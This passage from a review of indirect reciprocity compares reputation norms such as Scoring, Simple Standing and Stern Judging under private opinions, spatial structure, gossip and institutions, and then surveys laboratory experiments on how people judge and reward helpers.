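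Here α is the rate of assessment errors and ε is the chance that intended help fails. Simple Standing and Stern Judging have the same requirement when reputations are public and observers don't mistake refusals for help. Scoring can therefore be as easy to protect as these more complex norms if local and global play are suitably balanced.

However, protecting the strategy does not ensure cooperation. In a neighbourhood without an unconditional cooperator, one failed gift sets off a series of refusals between Tit-for-Tat players. The players never resume cooperating, because nobody in this model helps by accident. A donor who refuses a neighbour also loses their public reputation.

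The model's equations show how much this matters. The next table uses b = 5, c = 1, one neighbour per person and both error rates at 0.02. It compares Tit-for-Tat with a forgiving strategy that helps a neighbour if the neighbour's last local act was to help, or if their public reputation is good:

| Behaviour towards neighbours | Share of local games that keeps out both rivals | Cooperation rate within that range |
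|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 73% to 79% | under 1% |
| Help if either piece of information is favourable | 61% to 73% | about 92% |

The forgiving strategy recovers because a good public reputation can restart cooperation after a failed gift. Defectors gain little from this forgiveness because they rarely have either a good local record or a good reputation. When errors are frequent, defectors more often get good reputations by mistake, so this protection can fail. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that, at error rates of 20% with b = 3, the most forgiving strategy could keep out both rivals when people had two neighbours but not when they had one.

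Larger neighbourhoods make it harder for Tit-for-Tat players to resist both rivals, and if neighbourhoods are large enough, no balance of local and global games lets them do so. The test of resistance is also local, comparing a newcomer only with its neighbours, whose earnings rise when the newcomer is an unconditional cooperator. Someone elsewhere could still earn more by switching to unconditional cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues defend the local test because people in their model imitate only neighbours, and defectors who take over even one neighbourhood have destroyed cooperation there.

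### When it helps to meet people unlike oneself

Clusters form because neighbours copy each other, so people mostly meet others with the same strategy. But Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation*, found that meeting unlike partners can also promote cooperation. They studied discriminators who used Scoring, saw only some of what others did and sometimes forgot it. When discriminators knew nothing about someone, they helped half the time. The benefit of help was ten times its cost, and people played for ten rounds.

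When people met at random, a population with enough discriminators cycled between unconditional cooperators, defectors and discriminators, and a large disturbance could leave only defectors. When people were 2% less likely to meet and observe their own type, all three strategies settled into a stable mixture. At 7%, defectors disappeared, leaving a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators.

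Discriminators benefit more from meeting unconditional cooperators, who always help them, than from meeting other discriminators, who may refuse. More discriminators can then survive in a mixture of the two types, and they refuse defectors often enough to keep them out. Increasing contact between people of the same type could produce a stable mixture of unconditional cooperators and defectors, but not of cooperators and discriminators.

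This fits the finding from the ring simulations that Scoring produced the most cooperation when clusters of discriminators and unconditional cooperators were small and closely mixed, so that many discriminators had cooperators next to them. Large blocks of discriminators are less useful under Scoring than under Simple Standing, because under Scoring a refusal at the edge of a block can start a series of refusals inside it.

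Brush and colleagues also modelled whom people interact with separately from whom they observe. Cooperation became more stable when discriminators mainly observed other discriminators. Discriminators then knew less about unconditional cooperators and helped them less often, which limited the spread of a strategy that defectors could exploit.

For a similar reason, better information sometimes let defectors in. When discriminators watched 30% of the population in each round and remembered 60% of what they knew from one round to the next, a stable mixture without defectors existed. If they remembered everything, defectors could enter the mixture, because better memory had brought unconditional cooperators more help and they had displaced some of the discriminators. Watching more people as well eventually removed the defectors again. The effect disappears if discriminators always help anyone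 they know nothing about.

The model contains no errors of action or assessment, so people may lack information about each other, but they never misread what they see. It therefore gives little indication of how much assortment would be necessary if observers often misread acts. In the model, the amount required falls as people play more rounds and approaches zero in very long games.

### Cutting ties

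People can also choose their neighbours. Someone who leaves a bad partner doesn't have to keep refusing to help them, so observers have fewer refusals to misinterpret.

*Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (2014) tested partner choice in groups whose members could contribute to a common pot. Everyone could see everyone else's image score. Cooperation lasted in randomly formed groups only if they were small. On a fixed network with mostly local ties, cooperation in groups of four became stable after 100 generations. When people chose even a small percentage of their group members by reputation, defectors died out after ten generations, and full cooperation continued as groups grew larger.

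These defectors could not find new partners because everybody saw the same score. A person given a bad score by mistake would be excluded too. Searching for better partners may also take effort, so *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (2016) made players pay a one-time cost to look beyond their local area. Players drop the distant partner with the worst reputation and connect to the person with the best reputation they can find.

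Reputation adds less when people soon learn about their partners from their own experience. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) studied a different game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Players could already cut ties based on how their own games went. Letting them hear about others' offers doubled the number of ties they changed but didn't improve the outcome. Most players had so few neighbours that they would soon have played against the person they heard about.

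When opinions are private, cutting ties can divide a population. In *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019), two people strengthen their relationship when they cooperate and weaken it when one defects. Before acting, they ask others about their partner. Some people listen only to friends. Others also listen to enemies and conclude the opposite, so an enemy's enemy becomes a friend.

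When nobody changed strategy, people who listened only to their friends formed many small communities whose members cooperated with each other but not with outsiders. People who also used their enemies' opinions split into two hostile camps in 93% of simulations and formed one friendly group in the other 7%. The two camps resemble those that form under Stern Judging.

When strategies could spread, people who listened only to friends survived against defectors, but their communities were so small that cooperation across the population stayed low. Adding some people who also used enemies' opinions connected the communities and raised cooperation. But these people sometimes befriended isolated defectors because they shared enemies. As people who used enemies' opinions became more numerous, defectors invaded, the groups dissolved and the cycle began again. More memory increased cooperation but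 sped up the cycle, from 6 to 24 cycles per 1,000 generations. Avoiding people with bad reputations can therefore protect a small group without producing lasting cooperation in the wider population.

### Space, norm or better information?

The ring simulations vary the number of neighbours, but everyone still sees every act. The benefit of a small neighbourhood under Scoring therefore can't come from seeing more, although people do deal directly with each neighbour more often. Murase and Hilbe compare population structure and norm more cleanly. They simulated private reputations in a single population of 50, and then in many groups of 50 whose members played only with each other. In both cases, people saw everything that happened among the 50 people they could meet. The main difference was that people in groups occasionally copied someone from another group.

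The researchers also let far more strategies compete than earlier studies had. They paired all assessment rules of up to third order with all action rules and removed duplicates, which left 2,080 strategies. In the single population, average cooperation stayed below 20%. Followers of Standing, Consistent Standing or Staying could displace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then replaced these followers, either directly or by way of another norm, and defectors returned.

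With many groups, cooperation was almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates. Standing and a close variant of it usually spread first. A few groups of defectors survived and prevented unconditional cooperators from taking over the whole population. Groups that cooperated earned more, so outsiders were more likely to copy them. This worked only when there were enough groups to maintain some variety.

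When the researchers allowed only rules that ignore the donor's previous reputation, cooperation was close to zero in the single population and mostly below 50% in groups. Population structure therefore made a large difference, but only with a suitable norm. People had the same information in both settings, so the gain came from competition between groups and from slow, mostly local imitation.

Structure can also reduce cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) found that, for people who meet the same partners repeatedly, dividing a population into groups increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperation was small, reduced it when the benefit was intermediate and made no difference when it was large. At intermediate benefits, groups made the most successful cooperative strategy less likely to spread.

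In *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed*, David-Barrett (2022) isolated the effect of information instead. He compared all 59 possible networks in which ten people have four partners each. The networks differ in how often a person's partners are also each other's partners, which matters for gossip because people can warn each other only about someone they both know.

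One of the ten people was a cheater, and the other nine cooperated with anyone they didn't suspect. A player refused a partner after being cheated, or when enough trusted friends reported that the partner was a cheater. David-Barrett calculated how many games an average person had to play before cooperators earned more than the cheater. The number fell as more partners knew each other, and it was below one once about 30% of the possible triangles were closed. At that point, cooperators were earning more than the cheater before the cheater had met every partner.

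Everyone in these networks had the same number of partners, so a small neighbourhood alone can't account for the difference. The advantage came from partners who could tell each other what they had seen. But nobody in the model misreported what they had seen or changed strategy, so it shows how quickly gossip can expose a cheater but not what happens when the gossip is wrong.

In *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks*, Avin and Dayan-Rosenman found that more closely connected neighbourhoods let people cooperate with shorter memories or while keeping track of fewer people, though populations took longer to reach cooperation. They suggest that this could help explain why groups without formal enforcement tend to be close-knit, while groups whose membership changes quickly tend not to be.

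## Do the remedies work because they make people agree?

Most of the failures described so far began with two people disagreeing about a third, so a remedy might work simply by making people agree. Murase and Hilbe (2024) argue for a version of this idea in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. In their model, whether a norm can sustain cooperation depends on how strongly people's opinions are correlated. It doesn't matter whether the correlation comes from watching the same events, gossiping or following an authority.

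### What counts as agreement

Let h be the share of people whom a typical person regards as good, and suppose Ann and Ben each have an opinion of Dan. Murase and Hilbe write h_G for the chance that Ben regards Dan as good if Ann does, and h_B for the chance that Ben regards him as good if Ann doesn't. With public reputations, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0. If opinions are independent, both equal h.

Two people can therefore agree about almost everyone even though their opinions are uncorrelated. Under "look twice, forgive once", 99.8% of opinions are good, so Ann and Ben hold the same view of 99.6% of people. But if Ann is one of the few who think badly of Dan, Ben still has a 99.8% chance of thinking well of him.

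Discriminators need people's opinions to be correlated. As an earlier section explained, they can't do better than both unconditional strategies if opinions are independent and each act has one observer.

Murase and Hilbe prove the same result. They also show that a newcomer who helps at random, exactly as often as the residents do, looks like a resident to everyone and can drift into the population. This second argument also applies to reputations with more than two values and to norms that use the donor's previous reputation.

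The argument covers only two strategies at a time, so it doesn't rule out the mixtures of discriminators and unconditional cooperators that form under Simple Standing. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether random helpers could break up such a mixture.

### How much correlation does each norm need?

When opinions are correlated, Ann's own opinion of Dan helps her predict how observers will judge her. Under Simple Standing, helping Dan improves her reputation only with observers who think he is good. Under Stern Judging, it also damages her reputation with the rest. If assessments are wrong at a rate e and intended help never fails, Murase and Hilbe's conditions for discriminators to be stable reduce to

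Simple Standing: 1/[(1 − 2e)h_G] < b/c < 1/[(1 − 2e)h_B]

Stern Judging: b/c > 1/[(1 − 2e)(2h_G − 1)]

The lower limits ensure that people gain by helping those they regard as good, and the upper limit for Simple Standing ensures that they don't gain by helping those they regard as bad. If opinions are independent, h_G equals h_B and no benefit satisfies both limits. Stern Judging has a similar upper condition, but it always holds because h_B never exceeds one half.

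With 2% assessment errors, the formulas give:

| h_G | Stern Judging: share regarded as good | Stern Judging: stable if b/c is | Simple Standing: share regarded as good | Simple Standing: stable if b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | never | – | – |
| 60% | 55% | above 5.2 | – | – |
| 80% | 71% | above 1.7 | – | – |
| 90% | 82% | above 1.3 | 89% | 1.16 to 1.23 |
| 98% | 94% | above 1.09 | 96% | 1.06 to 2.1 |
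| 99.5% | 97% | above 1.05 | 98% | 1.05 to 5.3 |
| 100% | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | above 1.04 |

The dashes mark values that don't occur under Simple Standing, where h_G is 87.5% even if opinions are independent.

At b = 5 and c = 1, Stern Judging is stable once h_G passes about 60%, while Simple Standing needs more than 99%. The thresholds differ because Stern Judging only has to keep out defectors, which takes a modest correlation, but Simple Standing has to keep out unconditional cooperators. These cooperators gain from helping Dan whenever some observers have a better opinion of him than Ann does.

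However, the norm also affects how much correlation there is. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations of 100 people who all saw every act, h_G was about 98% under Simple Standing and 50% under Stern Judging. Stern Judging therefore needs little correlation but removes what there is, so it gains the most when something else aligns opinions. Simple Standing keeps opinions closely aligned without help, but not closely enough to keep out unconditional cooperators when the benefit is large.

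These conditions cover only newcomers who act differently. Murase and Hilbe point out that a newcomer who judged others by a different rule, one that produced more agreement, might still invade.

### Groups that share opinions only among themselves

Opinions can be more correlated between some people than others. Kessinger and Plotkin (2022), in *Indirect reciprocity in populations with group structure*, divide a population into groups that share opinions within the group but not across groups, as in the earlier example of empathy confined to one's own group. Everyone plays with everyone, regardless of group. Having one group is equivalent to public reputation, and having a very large number of groups is equivalent to private reputation with one observer per act.

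Their equations give these results for equal groups under Stern Judging, with both error rates at 0.02:

| Number of groups | Share regarded as good | b/c needed to resist defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 72% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 56% | 5.0 |

People within a group agree completely however many groups there are. Average agreement falls as the number of groups increases because a donor's own group makes up a smaller share of the observers, and the other groups are almost evenly split about the donor.

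With Kessinger and Plotkin's values of b = 2 and c = 1, defectors take over under Stern Judging when there are three or more groups, and under Shunning when there are two or more. Simple Standing keeps defectors out, but with five or more groups its discriminators coexist with unconditional cooperators.

The same arrangement produces unintended favouritism. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) notes that earlier models explained favouritism by a double standard, such as approving of help to insiders and disapproving of help to outsiders. In the paper's model, everyone applies the same rule to insiders and outsiders. Each group has an observer who shares judgements with its members, and people meet someone from their own group with probability θ.

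Under Stern Judging with 2% assessment errors, people help 98% of their own group and 50% of outsiders. The gap doesn't depend on how many groups there are or how often they meet. Under Simple Standing, the gap is only about e/θ, where e is the error rate and θ is the share of encounters that are within groups, or 4 percentage points if that share is half.

Whether discriminators survive does depend on θ. When errors are rare and there are many groups, Nakamura and Masuda's condition for survival approaches b/c > 1/θ under Stern Judging and b/c < 1/(1 − θ) under Simple Standing. If people deal with their own group four times out of five (θ = 0.8), the ratio must be above 1.25 under Stern Judging and below 5 under Simple Standing. If they do so only half the time (θ = 0.5), it must be above 2 under Stern Judging and below 2 under Simple Standing, so no ratio satisfies both conditions.

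Keeping to one's own group therefore protects both norms. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, strong isolation can keep Stern Judging stable with as many as five groups when b = 2. Isolation would also spread, because a newcomer who deals with outsiders less than the residents do will meet more people who share its opinions and earn more. Unless help between groups is worth more than help within them, populations in the model evolve towards ever greater isolation. They keep cooperating by giving up contact with most of the people who could have helped them.

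### Camps that form by themselves

In those models, the researcher sets the group boundaries. *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012) showed that Stern Judging can produce boundaries in a population that starts without any.

Everyone in their model watches every act, and nobody makes errors. At the start, each person regards each other person as good with probability p, independently of what anyone else thinks. As in the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, each act then divides opinion about the donor along the same lines as opinion about the recipient.

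Eventually, the two groups that disagree about one person come to disagree about everyone. They form two camps, with shares p and 1 − p of the population. Members of each camp help each other and refuse to help anyone in the other camp.

Discriminators in these camps resist invasion if

b/c > ½[1/(2p − 1)² + 1]

This table shows what follows from the formula:

| Size of the two camps | Share of encounters with help | b/c needed |
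|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 1.3 |
| 75% and 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| 67% and 33% | 56% | 5 |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 13 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | none is enough |

A defector does well here because one camp approves of any refusal that the other condemns. If the camps are equal, defectors receive as much help as anyone else and give none.

The measure of correlation leads to the same thresholds. With camps of 67% and 33%, h_G is 60%, and Murase and Hilbe's condition without errors gives a threshold of 1/(2 × 0.6 − 1) = 5. Stability depends on correlation across the whole population, and the average correlation is zero when people agree perfectly with half of the population and disagree perfectly with the other half.

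Of the 16 assessment rules that Oishi and colleagues examined, only Stern Judging produced hostile camps. Under 12 of the others, all observers judge at least one of the donor's two possible acts the same way, and everyone eventually agrees about everyone. These 12 include Simple Standing, under which the population ends up fully cooperative, and Shunning, under which everyone agrees that everyone is bad and nobody helps. Consensus doesn't produce cooperation by itself, because the result also depends on what the norm leads people to agree on.

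### Gossip and institutions

Talking is the most direct way to correlate opinions. In the gossip model by Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, when people copy opinions from random peers for a time τ, the chance that two of them disagree falls to exp(−τ) times what it would be if their opinions were independent.

Murase and Hilbe's conditions give the same threshold as that model. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% assessment errors, Stern Judging becomes stable when τ exceeds 0.113, so gossip has to remove only about 11% of disagreements. Empathetic observers likewise had to take the donor's view in about 11% of judgements, because empathy and gossip enter the equations for average reputations in the same way. However, only 56% of opinions are good at that threshold, and raising cooperation much further requires much more gossip.

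Gossip also takes more effort in a larger group. If people in a group of N copy one opinion at a time from random peers, each opinion must be copied about τN/2 times between rounds of observation. At the threshold, that is about 3 times in a group of 50 and 56 times in a group of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe suggest that this could limit the size of groups that rely on reputation.

A public institution prevents disagreement among its followers by broadcasting one verdict to all of them. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin studied this arrangement in 2021, and Kessinger and Plotkin show that it is the special case of their model in which one large group shares its opinions and everyone else judges alone.

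A calculation for Stern Judging shows how many followers an institution needs. Take b = 5, c = 1, 2% assessment errors and no errors of action. Followers regard 98% of each other as good, and all other opinions are evenly split. If a share v of the population follows the institution, average earnings are:

- 2 + 1.92v for a discriminator who follows it
- 2 for a discriminator who judges alone
- 2.5 − 2.304v² for a defector

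Followers earn more than defectors once v exceeds 21%. If discriminators are no more likely to follow the institution when they are doing well, they earn more than defectors on average once v exceeds 34%.

Followers of an institution also earn more than people who judge alone, however few followers there are, so the institution can attract more. Kessinger and Plotkin found that when two gossip groups use the same norm and people can switch between them, the larger group has the advantage and grows until it includes everyone. The exception is Scoring, under which opinions don't depend on the group. They suggest this may help explain why societies have moved from competing authorities towards a single state.

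### Acting on what others think

Gossip and institutions change people's opinions. In papers from 2020 and 2021, Krellner and Han proposed "pleasing", in which a donor keeps a private opinion of the recipient but acts on what most observers think. If Ann thinks Dan is bad but most of the others think he is good, she helps him.

An empathetic observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. A pleasing donor instead acts on the observers' opinions. Both make it less likely that a donor acts on one opinion and is judged by another. But an observer gains little or nothing from excusing Ann, while Ann gains a better reputation by pleasing the people who judge her. A pleasing population is also safe from the newcomer who thinks badly of everyone as an excuse for never helping, because observers judge that newcomer by their own opinions.

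Under Simple Standing, donors need to ask very few people. In a large population with one observer per act, 2% assessment errors, no errors of action, b = 5 and c = 1, donors who act on their own opinions regard 87.5% of each other as good, and unconditional cooperators earn more than they do. If donors instead ask three people and follow the majority, they regard 98% of each other as good and help in 99.9% of encounters. A rare defector then earns 0.02, compared with 0.70 before. Unconditional cooperators earn almost the same as donors who ask, so they can still enter the population by drift.

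Under Stern Judging, pleasing can't stop opinions from drifting towards an even split, because disagreement about the recipient still passes to the donor. But if everyone watches every act and donors can poll everyone in a large group, each donor chooses the act that the majority will approve. Slightly more than half the group then usually sees the donor as good, which is enough for the donor to get help. With 2% errors, people receive help about 91% of the time and a rare defector about 13% of the time. In a group of 1,000, the average person is seen as good by only about 51% of the others.

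The people in such a group cooperate even though they hardly agree. Their cooperation depends on an accurate count of opinions, because a donor who asked only three of them would do little better than by tossing a coin.

Pleasing also has a moral disadvantage that the payoffs don't reflect. A donor who uses it will refuse to help Dan if most people believe he is guilty, even if the donor knows he is innocent.

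### Judging the recipient as well

People may not have to talk or take polls to learn what others think. Under "recipient image scoring", the rule by Tham and colleagues described earlier, observers mark a recipient as good when somebody helps them and as bad when somebody refuses. As Tham explains in Kobe University's account, someone who sees Bob help Charlie can infer that Bob, at least, considers Charlie worth helping.

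To see how much this can do, suppose observers use this rule for recipients and Stern Judging for donors. Everyone watches every act, intended help never fails, and 2% of assessments of either kind are wrong. Everyone's opinion of a person then starts afresh each time that person is a recipient, which is half of the time. The results at b = 5 and c = 1 are:

| | Stern Judging for donors only | With recipient image scoring |
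|---|---|---|
| Chance that two people disagree about a third | 50% | 7% |
| Share regarded as good | 50% | 89% |
| Discriminator earns | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Rare unconditional cooperator earns | 1.50 | 3.32 |
| Rare unconditional defector earns | 2.50 | 0.68 |

Here agreement really does explain the improvement, because the norm for donors and the information available to observers are the same in both columns.

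Observers could also do the opposite and sympathise with a person who is refused help. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, cite experimental evidence of sympathy for the victims of defectors. They studied norms that also update the recipient's reputation, but only under public reputations, where observers can't disagree. They found that these norms can speed up recovery from errors, but that norms that correct errors quickly need a larger benefit of cooperation to be stable.

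Suppose a person with a bad reputation regains a good reputation whenever somebody refuses to help them. A victim of a mistake recovers sooner, but so does a defector, who can refuse to help a good person, be refused once and then receive help again. Defectors then receive help half of the time, so cooperation is stable only if the benefit of help is more than twice its cost. Under recipient image scoring, being refused never restores a reputation, so defectors don't get this advantage.

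The drawback is that if Ann refuses Dan by mistake, he stays bad for longer. He can recover only by helping someone good when he is a donor, and until then people refuse him whenever he is a recipient. Since each role is equally likely, one mistaken refusal leads to one more on average. Tham leaves open whether people judge recipients this way. Her team thinks the tendency may have evolved alongside gossip and institutions, with each reducing some of the disagreement.

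### When agreement isn't the explanation

Full empathy is the clearest exception to Murase and Hilbe's account. It protects discriminators under Stern Judging even though opinions stay independent. Murase and Hilbe's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that observers judge by their own opinions.

Pleasing can also work with hardly any agreement, but gossip, institutions and recipient image scoring help Stern Judging by making people agree. Assessment generosity fails partly because private pardons create new disagreements.

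Spatial structure works mostly by protecting clusters of cooperators and slowing the spread of defectors, rather than by making people agree. It can also help neighbours agree if they share their opinions of others, but clusters can survive without that.

Agreement also doesn't make opinions accurate. If observers judge Dan separately and one of them misreads what he did, he loses one person's help. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, if a group's observer makes the same mistake, Dan loses the whole group's help until it next judges him. Nobody in the group has a different opinion that might reveal the mistake.

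## Do people judge, forgive and refuse help as the models assume?

In the models, people track who has helped others and use this to decide whom to help. Laboratory games suggest that people do this too, at least when researchers give them the information. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) had 79 people play a helping game for money. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been to others, but players could not repay anyone directly. Recipients who got help had higher image scores on average than those who didn't.

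In *Cooperation through image scoring*, Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 people in six groups. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above the average for their group and round, and those who got nothing were 0.46 points below it. This result held up in a second analysis only when the researchers left out the eight players who always gave and the three who never did, and measured scores relative to the group. They also found no clear link between a player's final score and income, so the experiment shows that people reward helpers but doesn't show that helpers earn more.

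*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) tested how much donors' information about recipients matters. In the experiment, 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, and others knew the recipient's last act. A third group also knew what the person affected by that act had last done.

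Students who knew nothing about the recipient gave about 75% of the time when giving cost $0.25 and 19% when it cost $0.75, although under Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, nobody should help without such information. Knowing the recipient's last act clearly increased giving only at the higher cost, while also knowing the context of that act increased giving at both costs.

Students also tended to treat others as they had been treated. They gave 71% of the time if they had received a gift in their last turn as recipient, but only 33% of the time if they hadn't. Most of the models leave out this effect. In 10 of the 12 sessions, giving was lowest in the final round, when a good reputation could no longer help them, which suggests that students gave partly to protect their reputations.

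### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

Norms that excuse justified refusals require donors to care whom a person refused.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews an early experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2001) that found no sign that people judge as the models assume. Some donors saw only the recipient's past acts, while others also saw the past acts of the people whom the recipient had helped or refused. Both groups of donors responded in the same way to recipients who had refused to help. Milinski and colleagues suggested that using the extra information might demand too much memory.

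Bolton and colleagues' students made only a small distinction between the two kinds of refusal:

| What the recipient last did | How often donors helped |
|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 85% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 58% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 36% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 33% |

The difference between 36% and 33% could easily be due to chance. The students seemed to care more about who had received a gift, but the evidence for this was also fairly weak when the researchers analysed each cost separately.

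Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, found that people were much more interested in the reasons for a refusal. They had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions in random order. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also look up what the recipient had known when making one of those decisions. Looking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

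Donors looked in about a third of cases, most often when the recipient's record was mixed. They mostly looked up refusals, which made up 62.5% of look-ups when looking was free and 87.5% when it wasn't.

In the study's regression estimates, when the recipient had refused someone, the odds that a donor helped the recipient were about 16 times as high if that person had three refusals on record rather than three gifts. When the recipient had helped someone, the odds were about 2.8 times as high if that person had three gifts rather than three refusals.

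These ratios apply only to donors who chose to look at the extra information. The largest group of players responded only to the recipient's own acts. Among those who consistently used the extra information, all but one rewarded justified refusals, and the exception rewarded people for helping others who had been helpful. Swakman and colleagues conclude that "standing" strategies, which excuse justified refusals, may matter more in human cooperation than "judging" strategies, which also condemn help to bad people.

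On average, donors helped 48% of the time when they couldn't look, 51% when looking cost points and 60% when it was free, but these differences were not statistically significant. Tateishi and Imada also describe a 2009 experiment by Ule and colleagues in which donors could help, do nothing or pay to punish. In that experiment, people who helped conditionally relied on the recipient's acts alone about twice as often as they also considered the context.

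### What do people look at, and what do they ignore?

In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) let 152 Japanese students choose what to learn about a recipient. The students played more than 50 rounds with computer-controlled partners. Helping cost 100 points and gave the recipient 300. After the first ten rounds, students could view up to four of ten facts for free before each decision. Five facts were the recipient's latest acts, and the other five were the records of the people the recipient had helped or refused to help.

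In 72% of decisions students opened all four facts they were entitled to, and in 14% they opened none. What they did with the facts depended on what they saw first:

- If they first saw that the recipient had helped, the other person's record had no significant effect on their decision.
- If they first saw a refusal, they were more willing to help when the person refused had a poor record.
- If they first saw that the other person had a good record, they helped much more often when the recipient had helped that person.
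- If they first saw that the other person had a bad record, the recipient's act towards that person had no significant effect.

Okada and colleagues regard the last result as evidence for Staying, under which observers ignore how people treat bad recipients. But it also fits Simple Standing, under which observers approve of both helping and refusing a bad person and so have no reason to care which the recipient did. The result comes from only 254 decisions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

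### Which assessment rule fits people's judgements?

Helping decisions also depend on cost, mood and recent luck, so some researchers ask people directly what they think of a donor. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* reports three surveys of 200 people each. In one story, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice. The third survey describes a donation game. Participants rated the donor on a scale from 3 to 15, with 9 as the midpoint. The paper's regression results give these median ratings:

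| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly neutral in all three surveys, and the middle half of the ratings lay between 8 and 11 in each. The ratings did not form two clusters, as they would have if the median had hidden a disagreement between followers of Simple Standing, who approve of such refusals, and followers of Scoring, who disapprove.

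The donors in these stories had no reputation of their own, so participants might have considered the refusal neutral or withheld judgement. Yamamoto and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving the donor a reputation as well. They collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift story, in which the donor and the recipient could each have a good reputation, a bad one or none. When a donor refused a bad colleague, participants generally left the donor's existing reputation unchanged, as happens on the three-step scale described earlier.

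This matches only half of the Staying norm, because participants also gave donors credit for helping bad people. Standing, the first of the leading eight norms, fits both findings, and Yamamoto and colleagues describe the norm they found as an extension of Standing.

In models with private reputations, Standing did much better when players kept scores instead of only calling people good or bad. The survey answers also suggest that people use a graded scale, because a single act moved a donor's reputation by at most one step.

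Other surveys suggest that people don't give equal credit for all help. Tateishi and Imada divided 604 people in Japan into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to rate donors in 16 versions of a giving game. Participants gave lower ratings to donors who refused to help recipients with good reputations than to donors who refused to help those with bad ones. When a donor helped, the recipient's reputation affected the rating more if the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other group.

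In an earlier survey by Mashima and Takahashi, which Tateishi and Imada review, participants considered it more generous to help a bad person than a good one, but less socially appropriate. They were also less willing to cooperate with a donor who had helped a bad person. Models use a single verdict for all these judgements. The surveys that fit Standing asked whether the donor was likeable and reliable, not whether participants would help that donor, so they may overstate how much people are rewarded for helping someone with a bad reputation.

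### How much do people forgive?

Bolton and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with Generous Scoring. Their students mostly alternated between donor and recipient, and donors saw only the recipient's latest act. Giving therefore pays only if it raises the chance of receiving the next gift by more than c/b:

| Cost of giving, and what donors knew | Helped someone who last gave | Helped someone who last refused | Difference | Difference needed for giving to pay |
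|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25, last act only | 69% | 58% | 11 points | 20 points |
| $0.75, last act only | 43% | 30% | 13 points | 60 points |
| $0.25, last act and context | 90% | 57% | 33 points | 20 points |
| $0.75, last act and context | 60% | 31% | 29 points | 60 points |

Students forgave more when giving cost less, as the theory predicts. The limit on forgiveness under Generous Scoring, 1 − c/b, is 80% at the lower cost and 40% at the higher one, and the students' forgiveness rates were below the limit at both costs.

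Giving was still not worthwhile in three of the four cases because students often refused people who had given. In the model, a helper always gets help in return if nobody makes errors. But when students knew only a person's last act, they refused helpers in 31% of encounters at the lower cost and 57% at the higher one. Even in the one case where the difference was large enough, students who gave more tended to earn less overall, perhaps because refusing near the end of the game no longer risked losing future help.

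People also seem to forgive one refusal much more readily than consistent refusal. In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, players who responded only to the recipient's acts helped 81% of recipients with three gifts on record and 4% of those with three refusals. This pattern resembles judgement based on several acts more than random forgiveness. The comparison isn't exact, since helping was much less efficient in that game and these players were a selected group.

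Yamamoto and colleagues' survey found a similar pattern. A good donor who refused a good recipient dropped only to neutral, and would become bad only after another such refusal. "Look twice, forgive once" gives people similar protection against a single bad mark. But none of these experiments tests whether people would wait to see a second act before judging someone. Okada and colleagues' students usually opened several facts, but they could do so immediately and for free.

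### Do visible reputations help in networks?

The models of spatial structure suggest that gossip helps close-knit groups to cooperate. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested this with 156 people who played repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some learned only the outcomes of their own games, while others learned the outcomes of every game in their group. Being able to build a reputation did not promote cooperation.

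The experiment casts doubt on the idea that making everyone's behaviour visible is enough to raise cooperation in a small, fixed group. But because the same people met repeatedly, they could rely on direct experience of each other, so the experiment doesn't show that reputation is useless among strangers.

Reputation may matter more when people can use it to choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis reported in 2011 that letting people change their network ties promoted cooperation. An experiment would have to vary both reputation and the ability to leave a bad partner to separate their effects.

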